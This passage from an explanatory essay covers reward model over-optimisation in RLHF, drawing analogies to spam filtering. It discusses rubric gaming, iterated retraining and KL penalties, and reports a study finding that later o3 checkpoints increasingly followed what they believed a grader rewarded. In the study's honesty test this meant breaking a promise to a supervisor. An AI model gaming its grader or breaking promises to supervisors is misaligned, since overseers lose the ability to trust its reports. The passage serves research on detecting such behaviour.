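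The explanation resembles the one for spam. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to add. When the researchers gave credit only for whole groups of criteria, and no credit for a group where the answer made a serious mistake, the score on the doctors' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the original model's score.

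The judges in these rubric studies were language models, which have biases of their own. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether two judges' scores diverge during training, because a fixed bias in one judge would produce only a constant gap. A bias against long answers could still make the scores diverge if answers grew longer. In the medical study, though, shortening the answers by 42% didn't change the score on the doctors' criteria, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

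### Refreshing the reward model

An engineer can collect new comparisons of the language model's current answers, refit the reward model, and train the language model again. This is repeated retraining, where the reward model corresponds to the spam filter and the language model to the spammers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again using a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank each round but never disappeared, and the improvements levelled off after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest comparisons, much as a spam filter trained on all its past mail should cycle less.

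Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. If the constants in their formula stay the same, dividing a given distance d into k rounds adds b d log k to the final quality, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Refreshing the reward model can also fail outright. Baldo and colleagues retrained theirs on the bad habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent new over-optimisation. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits the reward model for a video generator, so that it always has examples of the generator's current output.

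Wolf and colleagues connect these rounds to performative prediction. The convergence theorem does not guarantee that the rounds lead to a stable reward model, because a small change in the scores can greatly change the outputs. In the three-answer example, lowering the bad answer's score from 0.64 to 0.61 gives the good answer the highest score. A language model trained to maximize the score as far as possible would then switch from always giving the bad answer to always giving the good one.

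This case differs from spam because the engineer controls the system that responds and can reset it, while a mail provider cannot return spammers to the habits they had before its first filter. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting the language model from its original version in every round. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

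Engineers can also limit how far the outputs move. A common method maximises the average of

r(answer) − λ log[π(answer) / π<sub>0</sub>(answer)]

where π is the probability of the answer under the new model, π<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the original one, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Like a best response, this is a gain minus a cost, but here the engineer sets the cost. With λ = 0.1, the best solution in the three-answer example gives the bad answer 4% of the time. With λ = 0.005 it does so 69% of the time. Cheap writing tools take this kind of control away from an employer, who can't decide what it costs applicants to rewrite a letter.

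A strong penalty also prevents useful changes. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it acted like stopping the training early, and gave no better quality for the same distance moved. How far is safe depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

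√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The engineer should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 40%. Their experiments fitted this pattern closely, but they selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model.

Control over training also lets an engineer train the same language model against several reward models and record the outputs each time, without exposing users to bad outputs. This would measure part of the distribution map, which is very hard with loan applicants or spammers.

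### When the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader

A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

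They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when the users prefer them

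A positive gap means that the code followed the grader's preferences. The documents had to describe the grader and users as wanting different things, because a model that read only about the grader's preferences might infer that users shared them. As a check, the researchers trained other models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party on short coding tasks.

Across the o3 run, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend is an average over 14 coding tests, and its strength varied between them.

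The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

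| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. It was therefore not simply less honest. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. These results come from a single training run, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

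In the studies of over-optimisation, many rounds of scoring moved a language model's outputs towards what a new scorer rated highly. Here the documents only described what the grader scored highly, and nobody rewarded either copy for acting on them. If an engineer replaces a flawed grader, a model's behaviour may therefore change as soon as the model learns about the replacement, before the new grader has scored any answers.
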